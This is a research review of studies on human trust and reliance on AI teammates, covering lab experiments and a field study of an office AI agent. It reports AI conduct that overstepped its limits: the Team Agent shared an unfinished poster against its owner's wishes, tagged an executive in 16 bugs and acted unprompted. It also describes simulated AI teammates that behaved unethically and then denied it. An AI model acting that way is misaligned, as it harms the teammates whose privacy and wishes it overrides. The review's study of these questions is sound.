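Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, compared teams that believed one member was an AI with teams that knew all their members were human. University students designed a fitness app by text chat. Each had information that the others lacked, so they had to share it to make the right choices. In the teams with a supposed AI, a participant played the AI software developer, a technique called the Wizard of Oz method. Software developers in both kinds of team practised the same chatbot-like style,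 which included sticking to the facts and avoiding emotion.

The first study had 247 two-member teams, each with a designer and a software developer. Designers rated their cognitive trust, meaning confidence in a teammate's competence and reliability, at 3.95 out of 5 for a supposed AI and 4.25 for a human, a gap of a little over a third of a standard deviation. Their affective trust, which rests on emotional closeness and care, was 3.40 for the supposed AI and 3.51 for the human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Designers paired with a supposed AI also identified less with their team, but both kinds of team performed equally well.

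Georganta and Ulfert's main analysis, which combined the two kinds of trust, indicated that people trusted the AI less because they saw it as less trustworthy. This explanation is fragile because the estimated effect was −0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.26 to −0.004) that barely excludes zero. In the paper's table of simple correlations, having an AI teammate is also almost unrelated to perceived trustworthiness (0.01).

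The participants who played the AI also reported less trust, rating their trust in the designer at 3.57, compared with 3.85 among software developers who played a human. They knew that the designer was human, so suspicion of machines can't explain their answers. Designers may have written more curtly to a supposed AI, or playing a machine may have made people feel detached. If the conversations differed, the designers' lower trust was not purely a reaction to the word "AI".

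The second study used 106 teams of three, adding a marketing expert to each. The other two members now rated their cognitive trust in the software developer at 3.93 when it was supposedly an AI and 3.95 when it was a human. Trust in the team as a whole did not differ either.

Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a person working alone with an AI struggles to see the pair as one group, and that a second human makes this easier. Ratings of identification with the team fit this idea. In two-member teams they were 4.66 with an AI and 5.23 with a human, but in three-member teams they were 5.30 and 5.28. The results of *You, Me, and the AI* suggest another possibility, that a second human who treats the AI as an ordinary colleague reassures the first. People also depended on the AI less in the larger teams, where it held four of the twelve pieces of information instead of six.

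The studies don't show which of these explanations is right, because Georganta and Ulfert did not assign people to team sizes at random. They ran the three-member study separately, recruited over a third of its participants from a Dutch university, and paid participants more than in the first study. Women made up 60% of the three-member study's sample, compared with 48% in the first. Both studies also lost many participants because of technical problems, failed checks and teammates who dropped out.

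It is unclear whether team size made a difference. One study found a significant gap and the other didn't, but this doesn't show that the two gaps differ. According to the published averages and standard deviations, the gap in cognitive trust was 0.28 points larger in two-member teams. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.59, so chance could account for this difference. The gap in affective trust was larger in three-member teams. Georganta and Ulfert advise organisations to introduce AI teammates into teams with at least two humans, but the evidence is still limited.

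The second study also shows how hard it is to measure team-level trust. Ulfert and colleagues define team trust as a shared perception, so members of the same team should agree more closely than members of different teams. However, only about 11% of the variation in members' ratings of team trust lay between teams, a share not significantly different from zero. Averaging two members' ratings may therefore have combined two separate opinions instead of measuring a shared one.

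### A new colleague known only from a profile

*My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) reports another experiment, in which 127 people were asked to imagine being marketing experts at a publishing company. Each participant read about a five-member team organising an author's book tour. The team's data analyst then left, and either an AI or a human took over. The two replacements had matching profiles apart from the label. Participants never worked with the team or exchanged messages with anyone.

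Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy than the human (3.75 versus 4.02 out of 5) and reported less affective trust in it, but their cognitive trust in the two was almost the same. The averages from the three studies show that this pattern differs from the one in the two-member teams.

| Team | Cognitive trust, AI teammate | Cognitive trust, human teammate | Affective trust, AI teammate | Affective trust, human teammate |
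| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two members, after working together | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Three members, after working together | 3.93 | 3.95 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Five members, imagined | 4.24 | 4.28 | 3.58 | 4.02 |

Cognitive trust hardly differed in the imagined team, perhaps because the matching profiles gave participants the same evidence of competence for both analysts. The gap in affective trust was largest in this team, which had four humans. That does not fit easily with the idea that more humans make an AI easier to trust, but participants only read about these humans, so they could not feel reassured by them as they might by real colleagues.

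The experiment also measured what Georganta and Ulfert called trust behaviours, which did not differ between the AI and the human. Participants chose how the team should handle two situations. Letting a supervisor distribute the tasks counted as low trust, and deciding together counted as high trust. These choices may reflect how people like a team to run more than whether they would rely on the new analyst. The average score was only 0.58 out of 4, and people who reported more trust did not score higher. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would treat an AI and a human alike.

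### An AI label in a group game

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied whether people cooperate less when they believe that one member of their group is an AI. They put 236 participants into groups of three people and one computer program, which they presented as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The game multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players.

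Each token a player contributed therefore returned only 0.375 tokens to her, although it returned 1.5 to the group as a whole. If everyone contributed everything, each player would finish the round with 150 tokens, compared with 100 if nobody contributed. But a player who kept her tokens while the other three contributed all of theirs would finish with 212.5. This is a four-player version of the conflict in which each hospital ward does better by keeping its own beds.

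The label made almost no difference to contributions. Groups with a supposed AI contributed an estimated 0.4 tokens less per person, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues concluded that any effect was smaller than five tokens. The previous round's contributions, both the participant's own and those of the rest of the group, predicted contributions much better than the label did. The label also had no detectable effect on how participants played a later one-to-one prisoner's dilemma.

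Mutzner and colleagues stress that participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had contributed. The program always gave everything in some groups, matched the previous average in others and gave nothing in the rest, but the choice of strategy made no significant difference. If people didn't react to whether the fourth player gave 100 tokens or none, it isn't surprising that they didn't react to its label. The result may apply to large projects where nobody can see who did what, but it is weak evidence about teams whose members can see the AI's work.

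The estimate is probably also less precise than it looks, because the statistical model accounted for repeated choices by the same person but not for how the three people in a group influenced each other. The researchers had not planned the five-token test in advance. In addition, 44 participants doubted what they had been told about their group, though excluding them did not change the main result.

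The experiment measured cooperation, which can occur without trust. Participants who knew about the supposed AI considered it trustworthy and fair, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate. Those who trusted it more also contributed more, but this correlation may simply reflect that generous people are more trusting.

### An AI that corrects an adviser

AI can also change how much people trust each other. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser in an online simulation. In three of the six conditions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course choice. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, consulted an AI that found it, or received a warning from an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. Every student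 ended up with a valid schedule.

A mistake lowered trust in the adviser even though it was always corrected. Students who had seen no AI rated the adviser's trustworthiness at about 64 out of 100 after a mistake and 85 without one. Their average willingness to use the adviser again, rated on a seven-point scale, was also lower after a mistake.

| Who or what checked the schedule | No mistake | Mistake, then corrected | Difference |
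| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI that the adviser called on | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI that monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The planned statistical test found no significant difference between the three arrangements in how much a mistake harmed the adviser, although these averages suggest that an AI reduces the harm, especially if it monitors automatically. Based on the published figures, the gap between the first and last rows is about 1.4 points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.5. Because this is the most extreme of several possible comparisons, it is a reason to run a larger study but does not establish an effect. Kim and colleagues also report a Bayesian analysis that favours no effect, but it covers only the two arrangements with an AI, so it can't show whether having an AI is better for the adviser than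 having none.

Kim and colleagues asked separately about trust in the adviser, in the AI and in the two together, so their study partly tests the idea that trust has several levels. Among students who had seen an AI, whether the adviser made a mistake explained 8% to 11% of the variation in ratings of the adviser and 3% to 6% in ratings of the pair. The mistake had no significant effect on ratings of the AI. Distrust of one member seems to have carried over weakly to the pair but not to the other member. However, the students judged the team from outside, as clients, whereas the theory by Ulfert and colleagues is about a team's own members.

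Catching the mistake did not increase students' trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human they deal with responsible for the advice, whoever or whatever corrects it, but they inferred this from the trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility. Another explanation is that students had too little evidence to judge the AI. It was right every time it intervened, and it didn't show its reasoning or confidence level. An AI that sometimes raised false alarms might have produced a very different result, perhaps making students side with the adviser.

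The finding still matters for organisations that use AI to check professionals' work. If clients can see the corrections, a doctor or financial adviser may lose their trust over mistakes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and so may have reason to resist the system. The AI would help the client get sound advice and the employer avoid errors, but it would somewhat damage the professional's reputation.

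### An AI teammate that acts unethically

An AI can also lose trust through conduct unrelated to its competence. Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Ethical AI*, studied 40 teams of two people and one autonomous teammate. Each team completed three missions in a simulated environment. In every mission, the autonomous teammate did something ethical or unethical, then apologised or denied it. The researchers measured trust in the AI, in the human teammate and in the team, so they could test whether the AI's misconduct also affected trust in the others.

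*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports on focus groups with people who had done a team task with a simulated AI that behaved unethically. They trusted it less afterwards, and neither apologies nor denials restored their trust, but they still thought they could trust it to do its tasks. In Ulfert and colleagues' terms, they doubted its integrity but not its ability. A single overall trust score would hide this difference, which matters because a team might keep giving such an AI routine work while refusing to let it make decisions that could harm someone.

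In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) also used three-person teams, with a researcher secretly playing the AI. They report that their results differed from earlier research on AI teammates that failed through incompetence. Lessons about regaining trust after a technical error may therefore not apply after an ethical one.

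### Strangers and simulated AIs

In these experiments, researchers can give two groups the same teammate and tell only one group that it is an AI. Workplace studies rarely have this advantage. In an office, people who work with an AI differ from those who don't in many ways, including their tasks and managers, so a difference in trust could have many causes.

The Wizard of Oz method weakens this advantage when the person playing the AI behaves differently because of the role, as may have happened in the two-member teams. It also tests how people react to their own idea of an AI teammate. Georganta and Ulfert acknowledge that these ideas may have differed greatly between participants, and recommend asking participants what they imagined. They used people to play the AI because the systems available at the time could not hold a natural conversation. Current models can, so researchers could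 now repeat the experiment with a real AI and randomly assign the number of humans on each team.

These experiments were also short, and using a real AI would not change that. The student teams in Georganta and Ulfert's studies worked together for less than an hour. The players in the group game had even less time, since the whole study, including the instructions and final survey, took about 17 minutes on average. Affective trust usually takes longer to develop. Team members also had no shared history to judge each other by, and no later work together in which to repay a favour or hold a grudge. A small gap in trust at a first meeting could disappear within a week of good work, or it could grow if people who distrust the AI stop giving it work and so never see it succeed.

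The participants also had little to lose. Nobody risked a job or a patient's health, and the students who designed the fitness app could earn at most €6 extra. That bonus depended on the team's performance, so teammates had the same goal from the start. Of the experiments described here, only the group game made individual and shared interests conflict, and the other players could not see the supposed AI's choices. None of the experiments included an employer that had chosen the AI for its own reasons and would decide whom to blame if it failed.

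## Experiments that vary the task

The experiments in this section vary the task, rather than the teammates or what people believe about them as in the previous section. They change features such as the rules for sharing resources, the consequences of a mistake or the subject of a question. Some record what people do with an AI and others ask whether people trust it, but few do both.

### Asking for help and giving it unasked

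Experiments in Chiou's thesis tested how people share resources with an automated agent. Participants ran a simulated hospital, assigning patients and staff to six rooms, while the agent ran the hospital next door. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon. Each hospital started with three nurses, so it could not fill all six rooms without borrowing. The hospitals were busy at different times, so each could benefit from the other's lending.

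In the first two experiments, with 36 participants each, one side requested staff and the other accepted or refused, which Chiou calls negotiated exchange. Every participant worked with two versions of the agent. The cooperative version agreed to all requests when it had one or two patients waiting, and to half of them when it had five or six. The less cooperative version agreed to half of the requests when it had one or two patients waiting, and to none when it had five or six. It also asked for staff without checking whether the participant had any to spare.

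People cooperated more with the cooperative agent. In the first experiment, they granted 36% of its requests, compared with 23% for the other version. In both experiments, the two hospitals together treated slightly more patients when the agent was cooperative.

A third experiment, with 50 participants, used reciprocal exchange. Neither side could ask for staff, but each could give staff away, and the other side had to take them. The hospitals treated an average of 36.0 patients per round, compared with 32.6 under the request rule with the same pattern of busy and quiet periods. Chiou suggests that busy people concentrate on their own hospital and neglect to ask for help. Under the request rule, participants who started with a busy period made most of their requests near its end, when patients had already piled up. Chiou, Lee and Su later published the comparison in a journal article, *Negotiated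 and reciprocal exchange structures in human-agent cooperation* (2019).

The exchange rule may not explain the whole gain of 3.4 patients. Chiou also changed the interface and made the agent faster between the experiments, and she acknowledges that this makes the cause hard to isolate. In the third experiment, the cooperative and less cooperative agents led to similar numbers of treated patients. Participants gave the less cooperative agent 13% to 18% more staff than they had received from it, compared with 5% to 6% more for the cooperative one. The less cooperative agent handed out staff at random, and people often returned the favour during their own busy period, when they should have kept their staff. This did not help the two hospitals treat more patients.

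Chiou interprets lending as a sign of trust, because the lender risks not getting the staff back, but she never asked participants whether they trusted the agent. She measured only their general tendency to trust, which did not explain their behaviour. She told them to treat as many patients as possible, and after each round they saw a graph of both hospitals' results. A participant who wanted to raise the combined total could lend staff without expecting anything in return. Chiou also designed the workload to keep conflict between the hospitals low, so the results are more informative about coordination than about cooperation between agents with opposing goals.

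### When a mistake costs more

Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, tested whether people judge an AI's advice more carefully when more is at stake. Fifty-two people recruited online examined X-rays of imaginary creatures for an imaginary disease. Johnson told 28 of them that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and offered them a bonus of up to £4.50. The other 24 read that the disease was mild, and could earn a bonus of up to £1.50. Everyone diagnosed the same 40 X-rays twice, first alone and then with recommendations from an AI, which was wrong on 12 of them.

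In this experiment, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its right recommendations that the person rejects. Johnson reports the share of wrong recommendations rejected as "healthy distrust" and the share of right recommendations accepted as "healthy trust", although both describe behaviour.

Suppose one participant accepts 21 of the 28 right recommendations and 9 of the 12 wrong ones. Her under-reliance is 25% (7 of 28), her over-reliance is 75% (9 of 12), and she diagnoses 24 of the 40 X-rays correctly. Another participant accepts all 28 right recommendations and only 2 wrong ones. His under-reliance is zero, his over-reliance is 17%, and he diagnoses 38 X-rays correctly. Both accepted 30 of the AI's 40 recommendations, so a researcher who recorded only how often people agreed with the AI would conclude that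 they relied on it equally well.

The high-stakes group accepted more of the AI's wrong recommendations, although Johnson had predicted that higher stakes would reduce over-reliance. The groups did not differ significantly in under-reliance or overall accuracy, and the median trust score was 3.75 in both. When they had the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each decision than the other group, so haste does not explain its greater over-reliance.

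The high-stakes group also had a financial reason not to copy the AI. Accepting every recommendation would have given them an accuracy of 70%, but the larger bonus required at least 75%. For the low-stakes group, 70% was enough to earn part of the smaller bonus. Perhaps the frightening story and the harder target made people doubt their own judgement, but Johnson did not test this.

The result is fragile. The effect size was 0.27, which puts the p-value very close to the conventional limit of 0.05 if Johnson calculated the effect size in the usual way for this test. The groups differed significantly on only one of the four performance measures, over-reliance. Both groups also gave the same median rating for how important it was to be accurate, so the story and the bonus may have done little to make the high-stakes group feel that more was at stake.

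A much larger set of experiments suggests the opposite. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

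In the first of these experiments, participants with money at stake consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those without. Their share of right answers rose from 10% to 17%. But they still chose "I don't know" only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for people who had the same stakes but no AI. In another experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded participants of the stakes before every question, and the figures were 8% with the AI and 41% without it.

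With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with the AI were far below that, but their average confidence was 73.5, compared with 37.7 among people without the AI. If 73.5 is read as a percentage chance of being right, participants with the AI would have expected to gain almost 5 cents per answer. Penalties for mistakes do little to discourage people from answering if they are confident of being right.

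The two studies differ in too many ways to identify what reversed the effect. Johnson's AI was usually right and participants had to give a diagnosis, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues' AI was usually wrong and participants could decline to answer. The larger samples strengthen the evidence that small payments can reduce reliance, but such payments may not do so on every task. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave in which incentives did not stop people from following an AI that made mistakes.

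### Deciding when to silence an AI

People often have to decide whether to let an AI act before they know what it will do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of delegation in two live trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Teams of up to three people chose two AIs for each game. On the opening questions, any human or AI could buzz in and answer immediately, but a wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game.

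Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Overall, teams captured 79% of the points they could have gained by muting at the best moments. But only 9% of mutes came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The early mutes came nearly ten questions too soon on average, in games with 20 opening questions.

The comparison is harsh because Gor and colleagues determined the best moment knowing how the AI would perform later. A team that waited for a few mistakes before muting an AI would count as late, even if waiting was sensible. Teams also had good reason to wait for more evidence because they could not reverse the decision.

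Muting is also an imperfect sign of distrust, because a strong team could think highly of an AI's knowledge and still mute it. A right answer earned 10 points and an early wrong one lost 5, so an AI that was right more than a third of the time would gain points on average. But it could also take questions that its human teammates would have answered correctly. Humans were wrong on 20% of their buzzes, compared with 29% for the AIs.

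On the bonus questions, teams made a different decision, whether to adopt an answer after seeing it. They first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from both AIs, including muted ones, with explanations and confidence scores. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for an AI picked at random.

Gor and colleagues define over-reliance as giving up a right answer for an AI's wrong one, which teams did 1.7% of the time when they were initially right. Under-reliance means failing to adopt an AI's right answer after starting with a wrong one, and teams missed 3.9% of these opportunities. These rates are not comparable with Johnson's, because his measure of over-reliance includes errors that people would have made anyway. If the participant who accepted nine wrong diagnoses had made five of the same errors when working alone,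 Johnson's definition would count all nine, but Gor and colleagues' would count only the four X-rays on which the AI changed her mind.

Teams did much worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, failing to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. But they improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later in the tournament.

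The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best available, and the question writers targeted the AIs' weaknesses. Teams might mute a current model less often, but they would still have to decide whether to mute it before hearing its answer.

### Correcting the wrong decision

To adjust their reliance sensibly, people also need to know which AI caused a bad result. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played six games of naval battle with two AI advisers. DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft should protect the player's carrier, and OffenseAI recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players divided five aircraft between the two jobs over seven minutes and saw their final score when the game ended.

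The timing of the defence affected scores more than the timing of the attack did. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas DefenseAI tended to recommend sending several as soon as enemy aircraft arrived. But after a bad game, many players who had followed OffenseAI in attacking early switched to attacking late, even if they kept the same defence. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002), and Parakh and Feigh concluded that players had blamed the wrong decision and the wrong adviser.

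The change in players' behaviour is clearer than which AI they blamed for a loss. The attack and the defence drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who attacked later had more left to defend with. Such a player may have correctly seen that the defence had failed but chosen a poor way to fix it. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve. They also asked players to rate their trust in each AI after every game, but did not analyse the answers. The results therefore don't show whether a loss lowered trust in OffenseAI, DefenseAI or both.

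They also do not show that delayed feedback caused the mistakes, because no comparison group received immediate feedback on each decision and players could see running scores during the game. Parakh and Feigh also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, so a better one may exist. The study does illustrate a problem for organisations that use several AIs at once, because people could stop relying on one AI when another caused the failure.

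### Factual and social questions

The subject of a question can affect whose advice people want. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 Colombian university students 30 short scenarios in which they needed guidance, some about facts and others about relationships. The students moved a slider towards an AI or a human to show which they would trust, and the researchers recorded their choices and response times.

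The researchers analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches a threshold for one of two options. The drift rate is the average speed and direction of this build-up. The model also estimates where the person starts between the two thresholds, which captures any initial bias, and how much evidence she needs to decide, which captures caution.

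In this study, negative drift rates meant movement towards the AI and positive ones meant movement towards the human. The average rate was −1.26 for factual questions and 0.70 for social ones, so drift towards the AI on factual questions was 1.8 times as fast as drift towards the human on social questions. Students showed little general bias towards humans or AI before they considered the question, with an estimated starting point of 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral.

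"Evidence" here means whatever pushed a student towards a choice, including a stereotype that computers are good with facts. The students received no advice, so they had no evidence of any particular source's accuracy. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas found a correlation of 0.74 between drift rates and slider positions, and took this as support for the model. Some of that correlation is built in, because the side of the slider also determined the choice used to estimate the drift rate. The AI always appeared on the left, which could have shifted all the answers in one direction but would not explain why students leaned in opposite directions on factual and social questions.

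The study suggests only that these students preferred AI for facts and people for social matters. It did not test whether they would follow bad advice from an AI or how they would react to a mistake.

### Where trust and reliance came apart

The experiments provide much more evidence about behaviour than about trust.

| Feature of the task | What people did | Evidence about trust in the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
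| Exchange rules and a cooperative agent (Chiou) | Lent more to a cooperative agent when it had to ask | None, only general tendency to trust |
| Disease story and larger bonus (Johnson) | Accepted more wrong advice | No significant difference |
| Gains and losses of 10 cents (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Asked the AI less often | None, only confidence in their own answers |
| Power to mute an AI (Gor and colleagues) | Muted AIs more often after poor performance | Inferred from choices |
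| Score after a series of decisions (Parakh and Feigh) | Changed the timing of attacks after losses | Ratings collected but not analysed |
| Factual or social question (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas) | Chose a source, but received no advice | Preferred AI for facts and humans for social matters |

Subject matter is the only feature in the table that clearly shifted stated trust, and that experiment involved no actual reliance. Johnson's experiment is the only one that compared both trust and reliance across versions of a task. The groups differed in how much they relied on wrong advice but not in trust, although a sample of 52 could easily be too small to detect a modest difference.

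There are good reasons to expect such a gap. Whether a person follows an AI depends partly on how much she trusts herself. If a harder target makes her doubt her own diagnosis, she may accept more advice without trusting the AI more. A trust score also covers the whole session, while over-reliance in Johnson's experiment depended on only 12 of the 40 X-rays. People who couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong had no reason to report less trust after accepting them.

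In the tournament, a team could stop an AI from buzzing and still adopt its answer to a bonus question a minute later. These decisions are consistent if the team thought the AI knew a lot but buzzed too early. They also make sense because players could check its bonus answers before using them. The answer to a single question about trust in that AI would not predict both decisions.

### Whether small bonuses can stand in for real consequences

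The payments in these experiments were small. Chiou paid everyone $10 regardless of performance, and the Colombian students received only course credit. Players of the naval game earned between $15 and $25 depending on their results. The best trivia teams won $150, though the players took part mainly for the competition. Johnson eventually offered everyone the full £4.50 bonus, but participants didn't know this while working.

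Even small payments for accuracy can matter, because a participant on a flat fee can save effort by copying the AI and loses no money if it is wrong. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that over-reliance in experiments stems partly from misaligned incentives in their design, and not only from participants' failings. The 10-cent gains and losses support the idea that payment affects reliance, since people asked the AI for less advice when mistakes cost them money.

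A bonus is a reasonable substitute for real consequences when these are small and frequent and fall on the person who decides. A shop manager who loses a little money whenever she accepts a poor sales forecast is in roughly that position. A bonus is a much weaker substitute when the harm falls on someone else, such as a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis. Johnson tried to add that concern with a story, but nobody had to face a patient or a colleague afterwards.

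People may also be blamed more for one kind of mistake than another. Suppose a hospital criticises a doctor three times as harshly for wrongly overruling an AI as for wrongly following it. If she wants only to limit the criticism, she should overrule the AI only when she is more than 75% sure that it is wrong. In an experiment with a bonus that treats all errors alike, that threshold would fall to 50%. If she were 60% sure, she would overrule the AI in the experiment but follow it at work, with the same opinion of its advice. Raising the bonus from £1.50 to £4.50, or even to £450, would not reproduce the hospital's threshold, because the bonus would still treat both errors alike.

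## A field study of one AI agent in more than 20 office teams

In 2026, Qadri and colleagues interviewed office workers at a large technology company that had put an experimental AI system called Team Agent into more than 20 existing teams. These workers met the same colleagues every day and had to deal with the consequences of the AI's mistakes, which participants in short experiments rarely do. The paper does not name the company, but it is evidently Google, where all the authors work.

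### What Team Agent could do

Team Agent had its own account, so a team could give it access to chats, shared documents and code as it would a new colleague. It also worked in the bug tracker, where engineers record software faults. People could tag it to get its attention, but it also acted without being asked. It might file a bug after reading a discussion, schedule a meeting when one seemed necessary from a chat, or point out that a project had drifted from an earlier design decision. It could send private messages and react with emojis, and its developers had instructed it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate.

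The developers also built in some limits. Every member of a team signed an opt-in agreement before the agent joined. An administrator chose which folders the agent could open by default, and anyone could keep it from reading a message or document by adding the tag #NoAgent. In the group chat, it could not use what people had told it privately.

Over five months, the agent produced more than 11,000 responses for teams of researchers, product staff and technical support workers. That is about five per team each working day.

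In June and July 2026, three of the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, for 45 minutes on average. Eleven of the users were software engineers. Four had used the agent for the full five months, but eight had used it for a month or less, and four of those for only a week. The researchers chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent and asked each of them to recall a time when it had harmed the team. The interviews can therefore show how people gain or lose trust, but the number of complaints is weak evidence of how common each problem was.

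### Rules that nobody had written down

Many of the problems involved conventions that colleagues pick up without discussing them. People usually know which of their team's documents are out of date, but Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as current and cited old notes in discussions "like it's the law of the land", as one participant put it. It also mistook differences between successive versions of a document for errors. Developers on one team arrived in the morning to many notifications about its comments and lost working time going through them.

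On another team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, even though an executive would not be expected to help fix them. In a third case, a participant had saved an unfinished poster in the team folder. When a colleague asked about it, the participant said it looked good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent promptly posted the link. It had permission to open the file, but the participant didn't want anyone to see the poster yet.

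Avoiding these mistakes required little technical skill. They made people doubt whether the agent knew how their team worked, and some people changed how they used it. One participant began ignoring it after learning early on "not to trust it", while another felt obliged to "watch its every action".

Stricter rules can prevent some of these mistakes, but they have drawbacks. The developers had separated private conversations from the group chat to protect people's privacy. One participant found the agent less useful as a result, because a good programme manager acts on what people tell her in confidence without repeating it. Another pointed out that even engineers sometimes can't tell which information they should share widely.

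The agent's replies could also mislead people who had no particular trust in it. One participant said that colleagues had stopped responding to requests for help in the chat because they saw activity and assumed that someone was dealing with the problem, when only the agent had reacted and it wasn't helping. In a chat log, this might look like reliance on the agent, although the colleagues believed they were relying on each other.

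Team Agent did have successes. When a technical lead asked it for a design document, it found one that the lead had overlooked in the chat a month earlier, and the lead approved it. The agent also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to continue in a side thread.

### Chosen and imposed adoption

The participant whose vice-president received the 16 tags was relaxed about the agent's failings, saying "it's all brand new space, so I'm not incredibly frustrated". That team had given the agent a name and female pronouns. Another team had long been looking for ways to use AI in its report-writing, and a participant from that team compared the agent to a puppy that nobody trusts yet but that has potential. By contrast, someone who felt the agent was "thrust upon us" resented its unprompted remarks and called it "the person who speaks the most who is least invited".

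Qadri and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. People who felt they had a say in how the agent joined their team saw its mistakes as part of an experiment. Those who felt they had no say were less patient, so they stopped trying things out before they could come to trust the agent.

This is plausible, but the interviews can't establish it. Participants described the agent's introduction after they had used it, and someone who came to dislike it may remember having less choice than they did. Enthusiasts are also more likely to volunteer their team for a trial, and they might have forgiven the same mistakes even if management had forced the agent on them.

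There is better data on how people behave under a mandate. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant and fined those who repeatedly fell short. Only 14.8% of employees had tried the assistant before the mandate, and another 40% tried it in the first two months after. But 31% of the queries under the 200-query target were repeats or unrelated to work.

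The company later halved the target, and its branches made the change at different times, which allowed Gong and colleagues to estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the decline. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. As with the insurance clerk who has to follow a fraud detector, the amount of use is weak evidence of trust. The company kept a mandate throughout, so the study compares stronger with weaker pressure and does not show the effect of making use voluntary.

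People may also object to how an organisation introduces AI without distrusting the AI. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) found little opposition to AI itself in software teams whose organisation had introduced it. Team members felt strain from trying to fit AI into their work while remaining accountable and competent, a problem the organisation's plans had not addressed.

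### A participant who did not remember agreeing

One participant complained about the agent's private messages and did not remember "anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd by it". The developers had designed these messages to be opt-in, and the agent could start a private conversation only with people on an allow list.

In their technical description, Qadri and colleagues say this list contains individuals who have agreed to receive private messages. When they discuss the complaint, they call it "team-defined" and note that it depends on how an administrator sets it up and explains it. A team's consent is different from the consent of each member. If an administrator added everyone after a brief discussion, the list would follow the team's decision, but some people on it might never have agreed to receive private messages.

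The participant may also have agreed and forgotten, or may have accepted private messages without expecting some to criticise people's tone. Qadri and colleagues treat the case as evidence that human steps can undermine a design meant to protect people's choice. They do not report checking who was on the list or asking the administrator, though either would have been simple, so it is unclear which step failed. If the participant had forgotten agreeing, a reminder and an easy way to withdraw would help, but if they had never agreed, the safeguard did not work.

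The wider opt-in agreement raises a similar problem. Everyone on a team had to sign it before the agent joined, yet one participant still felt that it was thrust upon them. A signature doesn't show that a person felt free to refuse, since people may worry that refusing would deprive their colleagues of a tool they want. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of agents that stand in for managers, wanted a protected right to ask for human-only interactions because not every worker feels able to refuse an agent.

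### Autonomy granted in steps

Team Agent could take the initiative from its first day, but several participants thought it should have earned trust first. One said that a junior employee starts with easy tasks and gets more power after doing them well. Another complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space", and suggested trusting it to carry out instructions before letting it act unprompted.

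Some teams imposed such limits themselves. One treated the agent as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chats, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Another used it only in contained situations that a participant called a "walled garden". These limits reduce the harm from errors and give people evidence on which to base their trust.

A survey of software developers at Microsoft suggests that many people want to keep the final say. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 developers where they did and didn't want AI in their work, then placed 1,535 answers about particular tasks on a scale of autonomy.

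| Highest level of autonomy accepted | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| No AI, suggestions only, or work that takes effect after a person approves it | 74% |
| AI decides and acts unless a person vetoes it | 10% |
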